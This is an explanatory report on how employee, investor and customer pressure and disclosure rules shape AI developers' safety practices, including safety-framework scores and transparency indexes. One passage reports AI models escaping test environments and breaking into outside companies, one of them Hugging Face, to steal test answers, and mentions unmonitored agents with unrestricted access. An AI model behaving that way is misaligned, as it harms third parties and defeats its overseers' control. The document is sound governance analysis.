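# Market pressure on AI developers from employees, investors and customers

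## What market-based quasi-regulation is and how it is supposed to work

Market-based quasi-regulation is pressure that works like a rule, although no law imposes it. It arises when people a company depends on make their work, money or business conditional on the company's conduct. For example, if a company tests its products carelessly, an engineer might turn down a job there, a pension fund might sell its shares, or a hospital might move its software contract to a competitor. Each of these decisions gives the company a small reason to be more careful. If enough people act this way, being careful can cost the company less than being careless, and it may change its conduct without any regulator being involved.

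AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, seem exposed to this kind of pressure because they need scarce researchers, a great deal of capital and customers who keep paying. This is true of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Legislators have only begun to set rules for them. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and South Korea and California have also passed laws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to tell in detail how the new requirements will affect companies' risk management or the harm their systems do.

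The term "quasi-regulation" has another sense in regulatory policy. *Grey-Letter Law* (1997), a report by Australia's Commonwealth Interdepartmental Committee on Quasi-regulation, uses it for codes, guidelines and standards that government presses businesses to follow without making them explicit law.

"Regulatory markets" differ from market-based quasi-regulation, despite the similar name. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want, license private firms as regulators, and require companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. For example, a government might set an acceptable rate of fraudulent transactions for banks that use AI, and let the private regulators compete over how best to achieve it. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), describes a private regulator that requires developers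 of face-recognising drones to install particular cybersecurity features. Companies may be able to choose their regulator, but they must have one. Market-based quasi-regulation does not involve this kind of compulsion. Customers who dislike a developer's conduct can stop using its products, but they cannot force anyone else to do so.

### From knowledge to pressure

The mechanism has four steps. People learn how a developer behaves, they care about what they learn, they act on it, and the developer decides that changing would hurt it less than their action would. If any step fails, the pressure doesn't change the developer's behavior.

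*Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (2023) makes the hopeful argument that, given trusted information, the public would steer AI companies through its choices of products and investments, perhaps more effectively than wholesale regulation. The models for this are nutrition labels, energy-efficiency labels and the crash tests that encourage carmakers to improve their safety features. These precedents are encouraging but fairly easy cases, because an outsider can crash a car and measure the result, and the person who reads a nutrition label is usually going to eat the food. AI safety is often harder because outsiders can't readily measure it and the people at risk aren't necessarily the ones choosing the product.

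Much of AI safety is a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023), a theoretical paper on how informed sellers persuade buyers, gives medical services, car repairs and financial advice as common examples. A patient who recovers after an expensive treatment may still not know whether it was worth the money. Someone who uses a chatbot every day soon finds out whether it writes well, but daily use will not reveal whether the developer checked that the model could not help a novice make a biological weapon, or how well the company guards the model against theft.

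Buyers could instead wait to see how many accidents occur. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that customers and the public remain exposed in the meantime, and that some failures may be catastrophic or irreversible. Information about those failures comes too late to be useful.

Even fully informed buyers may have no self-interested reason to act on a product's harms. The usual cause is an externality, a harm that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. If a teenager uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the developer gets a subscription fee and the teenager gets the picture, but the classmate is harmed. Askell and colleagues give the example of biased software that predicts reoffending before trial. The people it is most likely to harm are the accused, who did not buy it.

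Developers' policies fit this picture to some extent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists non-consensual intimate imagery among the prominent risks that receive less emphasis in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers explain how they will identify and limit severe risks. This is weak evidence about incentives, since the frameworks mostly address weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers, and companies may deal with imagery elsewhere. Still, when the victims are not party to the transaction, the pressure has to come from people who care about them anyway. Some customers and employees do, and employees may be better placed to know about the harms.

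Employees, investors and customers then have to act. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided the possible actions into two kinds. Exit means withdrawing from a company by resigning, declining a job, selling shares or changing supplier. Voice means trying to change the company from within or as an owner, by complaint, letter, negotiation or vote. An engineer who objects to an AI developer's rushed release could use exit by resigning, or voice by staying and circulating a letter that asks for longer tests.

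Exit can put strong pressure on a developer, but it doesn't explain what is wrong. If candidates start refusing a developer's job offers, its managers know there is a problem but may not know whether the cause is, say, the safety record or the pay. Voice communicates the reason, but it takes time and sometimes ends the speaker's career. And because everyone who wants a safer company benefits from a successful complaint, each of them is tempted to let someone else make it. Hirschman later argued that critics had overstated this last problem. People grumble to each other whether or not they gain from it, and managers notice a hostile mood before anyone has organised a protest.

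Exit and voice can help or hinder each other. A threat to leave gives weight to a complaint, at least when it comes from someone the company would struggle to replace. But actual departures can weaken voice by removing the people most likely to complain. In Hirschman's best-known example, influential parents move their children to private schools, and the public schools lose the people who might have pressed for reform. Likewise, if an AI developer's most safety-minded staff resign, the remaining staff may complain less and the company's practices may stay the same. Exit is also of little use to an engineer who sees no employer that behaves better, or to a customer with only one adequate supplier.

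### When a developer gives way

Whether the developer then changes its conduct is a matter of comparing costs. Suppose it is considering a safeguard, such as an extra month of tests before each release, and call the cost of the safeguard C. Going without it risks a loss of labour, L, if staff and job-seekers notice: higher pay, empty posts, delayed work. It risks a loss of capital, K, if investors notice, and a loss of revenue, R, if customers do. Each group has some chance of noticing, written dL, dK and dR. A developer that cares only about profit will adopt the safeguard when

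C < dL·L + dK·K + dR·R

The right-hand side, the expected loss from omitting the safeguard, measures the total pressure. The amounts below are invented and can be read as millions of dollars.

| Group | Loss if the group notices | Chance that it notices | Expected loss | Expected loss if the chance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and job-seekers | L = 150 | 0.5 | 75 | 150 |
| Investors | K = 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 20 |
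| Customers | R = 300 | 0.1 | 30 | 60 |
| Total pressure | | | 115 | 230 |

If the safeguard costs 200, a pressure of 115 is too small to make the developer adopt it. If each group's chance of noticing doubles, the pressure rises to 230 and the developer adopts the safeguard. The groups are better informed, but they care no more about safety than before, and the safeguard costs the same.

Customers could do the most damage in this example, but they exert less than half as much pressure as staff because they rarely notice. Informing one group alone may not be enough. If staff were certain to notice and nothing else changed, the total pressure would reach only 190. Informing only customers would be enough if their chance of noticing rose from 0.1 to just over 0.38. Even if all three groups were certain to notice, the pressure would not justify a safeguard costing 500, because the three losses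 add up to 490.

The inequality is a simplification. L, K and R are what the developer would actually lose once a group noticed, so they already reflect how many people care and how many act. They also depend on replaceability, which is how fully another worker, investor or customer makes up for one who withdraws. If ten engineers resign and ten equally good ones start the following month, L is close to zero. The sum treats the groups as separate, although one public resignation might alert investors and customers too. C must include any business lost to less careful rivals while the tests run. The inequality also omits the developer's option of reducing the chance that anyone notices, either through secrecy or by advertising a safeguard that is weaker than it sounds. Either may cost much less than C.

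The inequality does not include the harm itself. If the lack of the safeguard caused 1,000 worth of damage to strangers, the pressure in the example would still be 115, unless staff, investors or customers acted on the strangers' behalf.

In the formal model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), the gap closes only partly when the customers are businesses that suffer the harm themselves and negotiate directly with the developer. A single provider of a language model first decides how much to spend on safety training. Competing firms then bargain with it over access fees, add safety training of their own, and decide how much to produce. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the main version of the model, only the agencies suffer the lost reputation or the penalties, so the provider gains from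 a safer language model only through the fees that the agencies will pay.

Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer costly accidents takes business from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because the fees do not pay it for the full value of its safety work. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that extra training would save the agencies 100 and that bargaining gives the provider 40 of this. The provider will then refuse to spend 60 on the training, although the group as a whole would be better off if it did. So R is the income a developer stands to lose, which can be much less than the harm to its customers. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. The case for relying on customers is presumably even weaker for catastrophic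 risks, since more of the victims would be people who never bought anything.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that companies seek only profit. Some people who run AI companies would pay for a safeguard even if it were unprofitable. Askell and colleagues also assume pure profit-seeking in much of their analysis, but they say they do not find it plausible and treat the result as something like a worst case.

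### How the idea entered writing on AI

The argument comes from the law and economics of product safety, where scholars generally accept that market forces give companies some reason to make safe products. Askell and colleagues, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, applied it to AI in 2019. The argument holds only if companies know how safe their products are and consumers find out too, either before release or from the harm that follows. Consumers who prefer safety will then refuse a less safe product or pay less for it, and its maker's reputation will suffer. The company must also expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for long enough that a bad reputation would hurt it.

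They concluded that AI companies have the same incentives as other companies, but apparently weaker ones, in large part because consumers are poorly informed. Buyers cannot directly evaluate the safety of a complex machine-learning model, just as they cannot evaluate that of aviation software. Even the developer may misjudge it, in which case well-meant pressure has little reliable information to guide it. They added that if AI progress came in sudden leaps, a company might build a system so far ahead of everyone else's that its advantage hardly depended on what customers thought of it. Market forces would then do little for safety, a possibility with no close parallel in ordinary consumer goods.

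That analysis was mainly about buyers. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) extended it to nine kinds of actor, including workers and investors separately. They argued that managers had reason to listen to workers with AI skills because such people were hard to hire and replace. They expected this influence to fade if universities trained many more of them or if demand for AI fell. Investors could complain, vote, sell, sue or replace the board, though replacing the board is expensive and rare. The paper is a survey illustrated with cases, and it does not estimate how much pressure either group can usually exert.

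*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei et al., 2025) focuses on four mechanisms: insurance, audits, procurement and due diligence. It also calls for better disclosure to make them work. In all four, the pressure comes from organisations that insure, inspect, buy from or invest in AI companies. The paper leaves out employees, who may see a developer's safety practices years before an insurer or a customer has reason to ask about them.

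## What disclosure research says workers, investors and buyers need to know

An AI developer usually knows far more about its own conduct than the people who might put pressure on it. Economists have long asked whether companies in this position will voluntarily share what they know. According to one influential argument, nearly all of them will.

### The unravelling argument

Suppose five developers sell models that look equally safe to customers. A fully informed customer would pay 100 for the safest, and 80, 60, 40 and 20 for the others. If nobody reveals anything, customers offer each developer the average, which is 60. The safest developer can gain 40 by proving how safe its model is, and the next can gain 20, so both publish. Customers now know that the remaining models are worth 60, 40 and 20, so they offer 40 for each. The developer whose model is worth 60 then publishes too. The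 last two models are worth 30 on average, so the developer whose model is worth 40 publishes as well. Only the worst developer has no reason to publish, and customers can infer from its silence that its model is the least safe. Economists call this process unravelling.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the result in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* presents it as a game between a buyer and a salesman who works on commission. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them and be as vague as he likes, but he can't lie, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume that the missing data are very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything.

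If this were true of AI developers, their customers would only need to treat every unpublished safety test as a failed one. A law requiring disclosure would then be pointless, because companies would disclose anyway.

In practice, companies often keep quiet. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, observe that highly ranked hospitals tend to advertise their rankings while average ones say nothing. Restaurants did not usually post their hygiene reports until the law required it, and in 1998 the US restaurant industry's trade association strongly opposed a requirement that restaurants in Los Angeles County display theirs. This is odd if customers already assume the worst about any restaurant that doesn't post a report.

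### Why AI developers can stay silent

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result. Several are doubtful for AI safety, including the assumption that disclosure is free. Suppose that credible proof of safety costs each of the five developers 25. The developers worth 100 and 80 still publish. The one worth 60 would keep only 35 after paying for the proof. If it stays silent, customers will group it with the two worse developers and pay it 40. So three of the five stay silent, and customers can't distinguish a fairly careful developer from the worst one.

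The argument also assumes that companies know the quality of their own products. Askell and colleagues warn that a developer may misjudge its own system, so silence can have an innocent explanation. A developer that publishes no test of whether its model helps with cyberattacks may have disliked the result, or may never have run the test. As long as some developers really don't know, one with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

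Compulsory publication doesn't necessarily solve this. In theoretical work that Dranove and Jin review, companies that must publish whatever they find may decide to look for less, as when a drug company runs fewer studies of side effects. An AI developer that had to publish every dangerous capability it discovered would have a similar reason to test less, so a duty to publish results probably needs to come with a duty to test.

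To understand what a company's silence means, customers also need some idea of how good or bad the products on sale can be. Cigarette makers had a reason not to explain the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because doing so would have put people off cigarettes altogether. An AI developer with the best record on some severe risk might likewise prefer that customers didn't think about the risk at all.

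*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people are sceptical enough when others withhold information. In a laboratory game, one player held private information and could choose whether to show it to another. The informed players showed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Customers of AI developers rarely get that feedback, because much of AI safety is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using the product.

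Competition may encourage disclosure less than expected. If two companies dominate a market, both may prefer not to disclose even when disclosure is free, because customers who can compare products more easily may force prices down. A company with good results may also worry that if it publishes them, people will expect it to publish next year's, which could be worse.

### When information changes conduct

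Laws can require disclosure where the market does not produce it. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who directed a research project on transparency at Harvard, studied the effects of "targeted transparency", in which a government makes companies publish particular facts in a standard form to achieve a particular aim, such as calorie counts on menus to reduce obesity.

In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) describe a demanding "action cycle" in which consumers have to see the information, understand it and use it when they choose. Companies then have to notice that customers are choosing differently, work out why, and respond by reducing the risk, rather than by lobbying against the rule or improving only the published number. These are extra conditions for turning knowledge into pressure, and many disclosure laws fail to meet them. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005)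 analysed 15 American disclosure systems in *From Food to Finance* and judged some highly effective, some moderately effective and others ineffective.

In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) argue that disclosure works mainly when the information becomes "embedded" in the routines of both the people who use it and the companies that publish it. Financial reporting is the standard example of success. Brokers and fund managers read company accounts as part of their job, share prices react quickly, and executives watch share prices closely. By contrast, reading a 200-page safety report on a developer's website is not part of a hospital manager's routine when choosing software.

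People may also use the information for their own purposes. The US government introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they counted calories and often ignored saturated fat, which mattered more for those diseases. If developers published a broad set of safety results, a business customer might read about leaks of its own data and skip the results on harm to strangers.

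The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure has repeatedly failed because it misunderstands psychology. Bubb, a law professor who reviewed their book, summarises their point as being that most people don't want to make every significant decision in their lives, let alone make each one carefully. This is a strong objection to relying on ordinary chatbot users. It applies less to professional investors, whose job is to make such decisions, or to engineers considering whether to spend several years at a company.

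### Pollution, restaurants and hospitals

The US Toxics Release Inventory, the first record of its kind, is probably the most encouraging precedent, because the law behind it required factories to report their pollution but not to reduce it. Manufacturing plants that release more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report the quantity to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures.

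Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that the first figures, which the EPA released in June 1989, were news to both journalists and investors. Shares in the companies that had reported pollution did worse than overall market movements would predict. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day of publication later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

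Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, but it is hard to say how much of this the inventory caused. Bui points out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the existing evidence came mainly from studies of share prices. A fall in a refinery owner's share price shows that investors learned something unwelcome, but even if the figures had stayed private, other environmental rules might have forced the refinery to stop polluting. Share prices may also miss part of the effect. Weil and colleagues report that some chemical companies began to reduce their pollution before the public or the press had reacted.

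This could have happened even if investors did not care about pollution and only expected lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter rules. They could also compare factories by pounds of pollution, but nobody has yet found an equivalent unit for the danger of an AI model.

Since the late 1990s, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a simple letter grade, A, B or C, in the front window. The grade comes from an inspector's 100-point checklist, with deductions for rodent droppings, unsafe food storage and staff who don't wash their hands. Customers see it as they are choosing where to eat, when they can easily go elsewhere. The grades made restaurants' sales depend more on hygiene.

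Fung and colleagues cite research finding that restaurant hygiene improved and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Later researchers disputed the hospital finding. Food poisoning comes in outbreaks, and a bad outbreak shortly before the grades began would make them look more effective than they were. The evidence that the grades changed what customers and restaurants did is stronger than the evidence that they made people healthier. An AI developer's score could likewise easily improve for years without anyone knowing whether catastrophic accidents had become less likely.

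Hospital report cards, which New York and Pennsylvania adopted in the early 1990s, show how disclosure can do harm. Dranove and Jin describe evidence that the cards may have led doctors and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. Suppose, for example, that a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, who each have a 2% risk of dying, and 20 very ill ones, who each have a 20% risk. The surgeon's expected death rate is 5.6%. Refusing the very ill patients would lower it to 2% without making the surgeon any more skilful. Statisticians can adjust for how ill patients are, but the surgeon can see signs of risk that are not in the data.

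AI developers would have similar opportunities. If customers judged a developer by the share of simulated attacks that got past its safeguards, the developer could improve that figure by choosing easier attacks. It could also focus on the risks the published score covers and neglect the rest.

### Who pays the rater, and which rater to believe

Few customers will read test results themselves, so a market for safety information needs raters to condense them. Several organisations already score AI developers. Raters in other industries have a mixed record, partly because of who pays them.

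A company that issues bonds usually chooses the agency that will rate them and pays its fee. The agency therefore has a reason to be generous if it wants repeat business. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics blamed the agencies for approving securities that turned out to be very risky. The agencies' defenders replied that ratings are slow to fall because agencies deliberately smooth them over the business cycle. Garages that test cars' exhaust fumes have the same problem. They may attract business by passing cars that ought to fail, and many local authorities in the United States send anonymous testers to catch those that do.

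Dranove and Jin report a theoretical result that reputation is enough to discipline a credit-rating agency only if much of its income comes from rating simple assets. Frontier AI models are not simple, and it could take years to discover whether a favourable rating was an honest mistake, so reputation alone may not keep their raters honest. Raters could sell their findings to customers instead of developers, but people who haven't paid can often copy those who have, much as a diner can skip the guidebook and join the longest queue.

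Honest ratings can mislead if developers choose which ones to publish. Suppose a developer's true safety score is 60, and each of three independent raters is equally likely to score it 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Each rater is right on average. But if the developer publishes only the highest of the three scores, the published score will be 70 in seven cases out of eight and 50 in the other, for an average of 67.5. Adding more raters makes the exaggeration worse. The remedy is to make developers publish every rating they commission.

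Raters may also disagree because they measure different things. This is a common complaint about environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores, which are supposed to tell investors how responsibly a company behaves. If one rater of AI developers gave most weight to privacy and another to protection against model theft, a developer that was good at the first and bad at the second could come near the top of one list and the bottom of the other. An investor who wanted to reward safety would be unsure which shares to buy, and the developer would be unsure what to improve and could quote whichever list it preferred.

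### Standard disclosures for AI

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) call for standard AI disclosures, partly because ESG scores are inconsistent. They fear that without common measures, investors will get "safety washing", the AI equivalent of the greenwashing companies use to look environmentally responsible. Their proposed disclosures cover seven areas.

Two of the items directly concern safety. Developers would describe how much adversarial testing (attempts to make a model misbehave) they did, how often they did it, what they found and what data they used. They would also report each quarter how much computing power they used for safety work, the stages of training and running their models for users. The other items are the sources of training data, energy use, how the developer intends its model to behave, its methods for interpreting the model's workings,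 and its open-source practices, including cases where released code or models could be used to cause harm.

The computing figure would be easy to compare, but it measures effort, not results, and developers would have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Results of adversarial tests are closer to what people want to know, but a developer that tests thoroughly will tend to find more problems than one that barely tests. Readers would therefore need to see the amount of testing alongside the number of failures, which is presumably why the proposal asks for both.

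Tomei and colleagues expect developers to object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. They reply that drug companies publish much about their methods and clinical trials while patents protect their products. This comparison only partly answers the objection, because AI developers may rely more on secrecy than on patents. Tomei and colleagues take the burden on small companies more seriously. They cite research in which tripling a start-up's compliance costs could turn an operating margin of 13% into a loss of 7%, and they conclude that requirements should depend on a company's size. The burden matters less for the few companies that train the most capable models, which can afford to comply.

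Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in a 2023 Stanford essay, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, that some disclosure rules would require information nobody can supply. Developers may not be able to list a system's likely harms in advance, and researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model is interpretable. Explaining each output could be prohibitively expensive for a system that produces millions a day.

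Guha and colleagues also question the value of disclosures about how developers build their models. Meta trained its Galactica model on a carefully selected collection of scientific publications, but it still produced false scientific information. A customer who knew only about the training data might have expected it to be more accurate. Guha and colleagues think that information about how a system performs, and how its developer tested it, is generally more useful to someone deciding whether to buy or trust it. On this view, the adversarial-testing item on Tomei and colleagues' list is more useful than the one on data sources.

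Researchers say disclosure is effective only if people can understand it, act on it and verify it. Enthusiasts for AI "nutrition labels" tend to overlook verification. US regulators long ago stopped checking food labels by random sampling, and in 1994 a government audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Even basic facts can be hard to establish. A 2020 presidential order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, but at most half of those that demonstrably used AI published a list. The border agency left out its face-scanning system because it did not classify the system as AI.

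Disclosure can also do harm. Details of a model's safeguards can help people get round them. Slow paperwork can delay an update that fixes a fault. And a reassuring but incomplete report may be worse than none if it persuades people to stop asking questions. These risks don't rule out disclosure, but together they are a reason to prefer a short list of test results that outsiders can check over a long list of everything a developer might know.

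In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion under the motto "trust but verify". They found the industry systematically opaque in key areas and without settled transparency norms. Besides publication by developers, they recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful incidents after release. Each source covers something the others miss. Staff can reveal that managers cut a test short, evaluators can repeat the test, and incident reports can show what it failed to predict.

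### What each group would need

A useful disclosure has to reach people before they make a decision, and employees, investors and customers decide at different times. An annual report might suit a pension fund, but it would not help an engineer whose employer plans to release a model on Friday. The three groups also need different facts. The engineer may already know the test results and need to find out who has the authority to delay the release. A bank buying the model can test its accuracy itself but has to rely on others to judge the developer's security.

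The table applies the conditions of use and verification to each group.

| Group | What they would need to know | How soon | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-seeker | Whether safety staff can delay a release, what happened when they last tried, and whether the contract restricts criticism after leaving | Before accepting an offer | Current and former staff; a lawyer for the contract |
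| Employee | Whether the planned tests are complete, what they found, and who decided to go ahead despite any objections | Before release, while managers can still change the decision | Colleagues who ran the tests; outside evaluators with access to the model |
| Investor | Which failures could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a forced withdrawal of the model, and whether the developer's controls work | Before investing, then before each vote or new funding round, and promptly after a serious incident | Auditors and technical specialists whom the developer does not choose |
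| Customer | How often the model fails at the intended task, how well the developer protects data, and what tests show about harm to other people | Before signing or renewing a contract, and promptly after a serious incident | The customer's own trials for the task; independent evaluators and public incident reports for the rest |

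## What outsiders can find out about AI developers' safety practices

AI developers publish hundreds of pages about safety, and several outside groups grade the developers on it. An engineer, investor or customer who read everything would learn a lot about what developers promise to do, less about whether they do it, and least about the models they use inside their own companies.

### What safety frameworks promise

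A developer's safety framework is its published policy on severe risks. It might, for example, commit the developer to having stronger filters ready before it releases any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, and twelve did so. Researchers from SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, compared them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). They took 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 25% for sparse details, and 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance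 and grouped them into four areas that count equally.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
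| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that matches the best real company's score on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Each of these commitments is already in writing at one or more companies, so their rivals would struggle to argue that it is impractical.

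No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many frameworks relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Investors can't tell whether a developer has broken its own rules if the rules are too vague. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. Scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

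The study can't show how companies behave, because the researchers read only the frameworks. A developer with excellent tests and a short framework would score badly, while one that ignored its own detailed framework would score well. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually contains them. A developer can also keep a promise that is too weak. It might set its danger threshold so high that a dangerous model stays below it, or hire an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

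### What developers report about models and accidents

Developers usually publish a report of safety test results, called a model card or system card, with each major model. These reports show more of what developers do than safety frameworks do, because they describe tests that have been run. But the results are hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies put their main models through many evaluations but often said too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat them. It also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model may score well if it has already seen the questions.

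In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies report results from tests of whether a model might work against its developer, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on these tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

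Anthropic also publishes a broader document every few months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of mid-July, including unreleased ones, and argues that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The report contains some embarrassing admissions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses. Another commentary, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists a case of unmonitored AI agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

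Admissions like these are fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent them. But a rival that admits no lapses isn't necessarily more careful, and a customer who only counted admitted failures would reward the developers that admit the fewest.

Outsiders depend heavily on the companies themselves to learn about safety failures, as the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. After OpenAI announced this, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The break-ins happened because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and nobody noticed them at the time.

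Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Both have a stake in the remedy they propose, a system of licensed private verifiers. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes it, and Hadfield co-wrote the proposal for regulatory markets. Their claim is a little too strong for the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's security team had also noticed suspicious activity. It fits the Anthropic case better, because before the search Anthropic would have had nothing to report, even if it had been honest and open.

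The company involved in an incident is usually the first to explain it. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that one incident was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than as evidence that its models had bad goals. It later backed away from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

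### Scores that compare companies

Wan and colleagues' transparency index scores companies on 100 indicators, including training data sources, the energy used in training, safety tests and usage policies. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven supplied reports on their own practices, and the researchers collected public information about the other six.

The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The team had changed many of the indicators, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies also stopped publishing information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but it didn't in 2025.

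Transparency is only loosely related to safety. A developer can earn points on the index by describing a poor practice clearly, and 34 of the 100 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. The index is better evidence about developers' incentives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an especially low position but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, published rankings may keep disclosure from falling very low without pushing the leading companies to disclose more.

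Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had published evidence of keeping the eight commitments they signed in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered matters such as adversarial testing, security and watermarks for AI-generated content. The researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met it.

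OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The average for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security. Some signatories also do little model development, so they may have few weights to protect.

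The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it says that the index aims at "creating reputational pressure" on companies. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, the averages were:

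| Company | Grade | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

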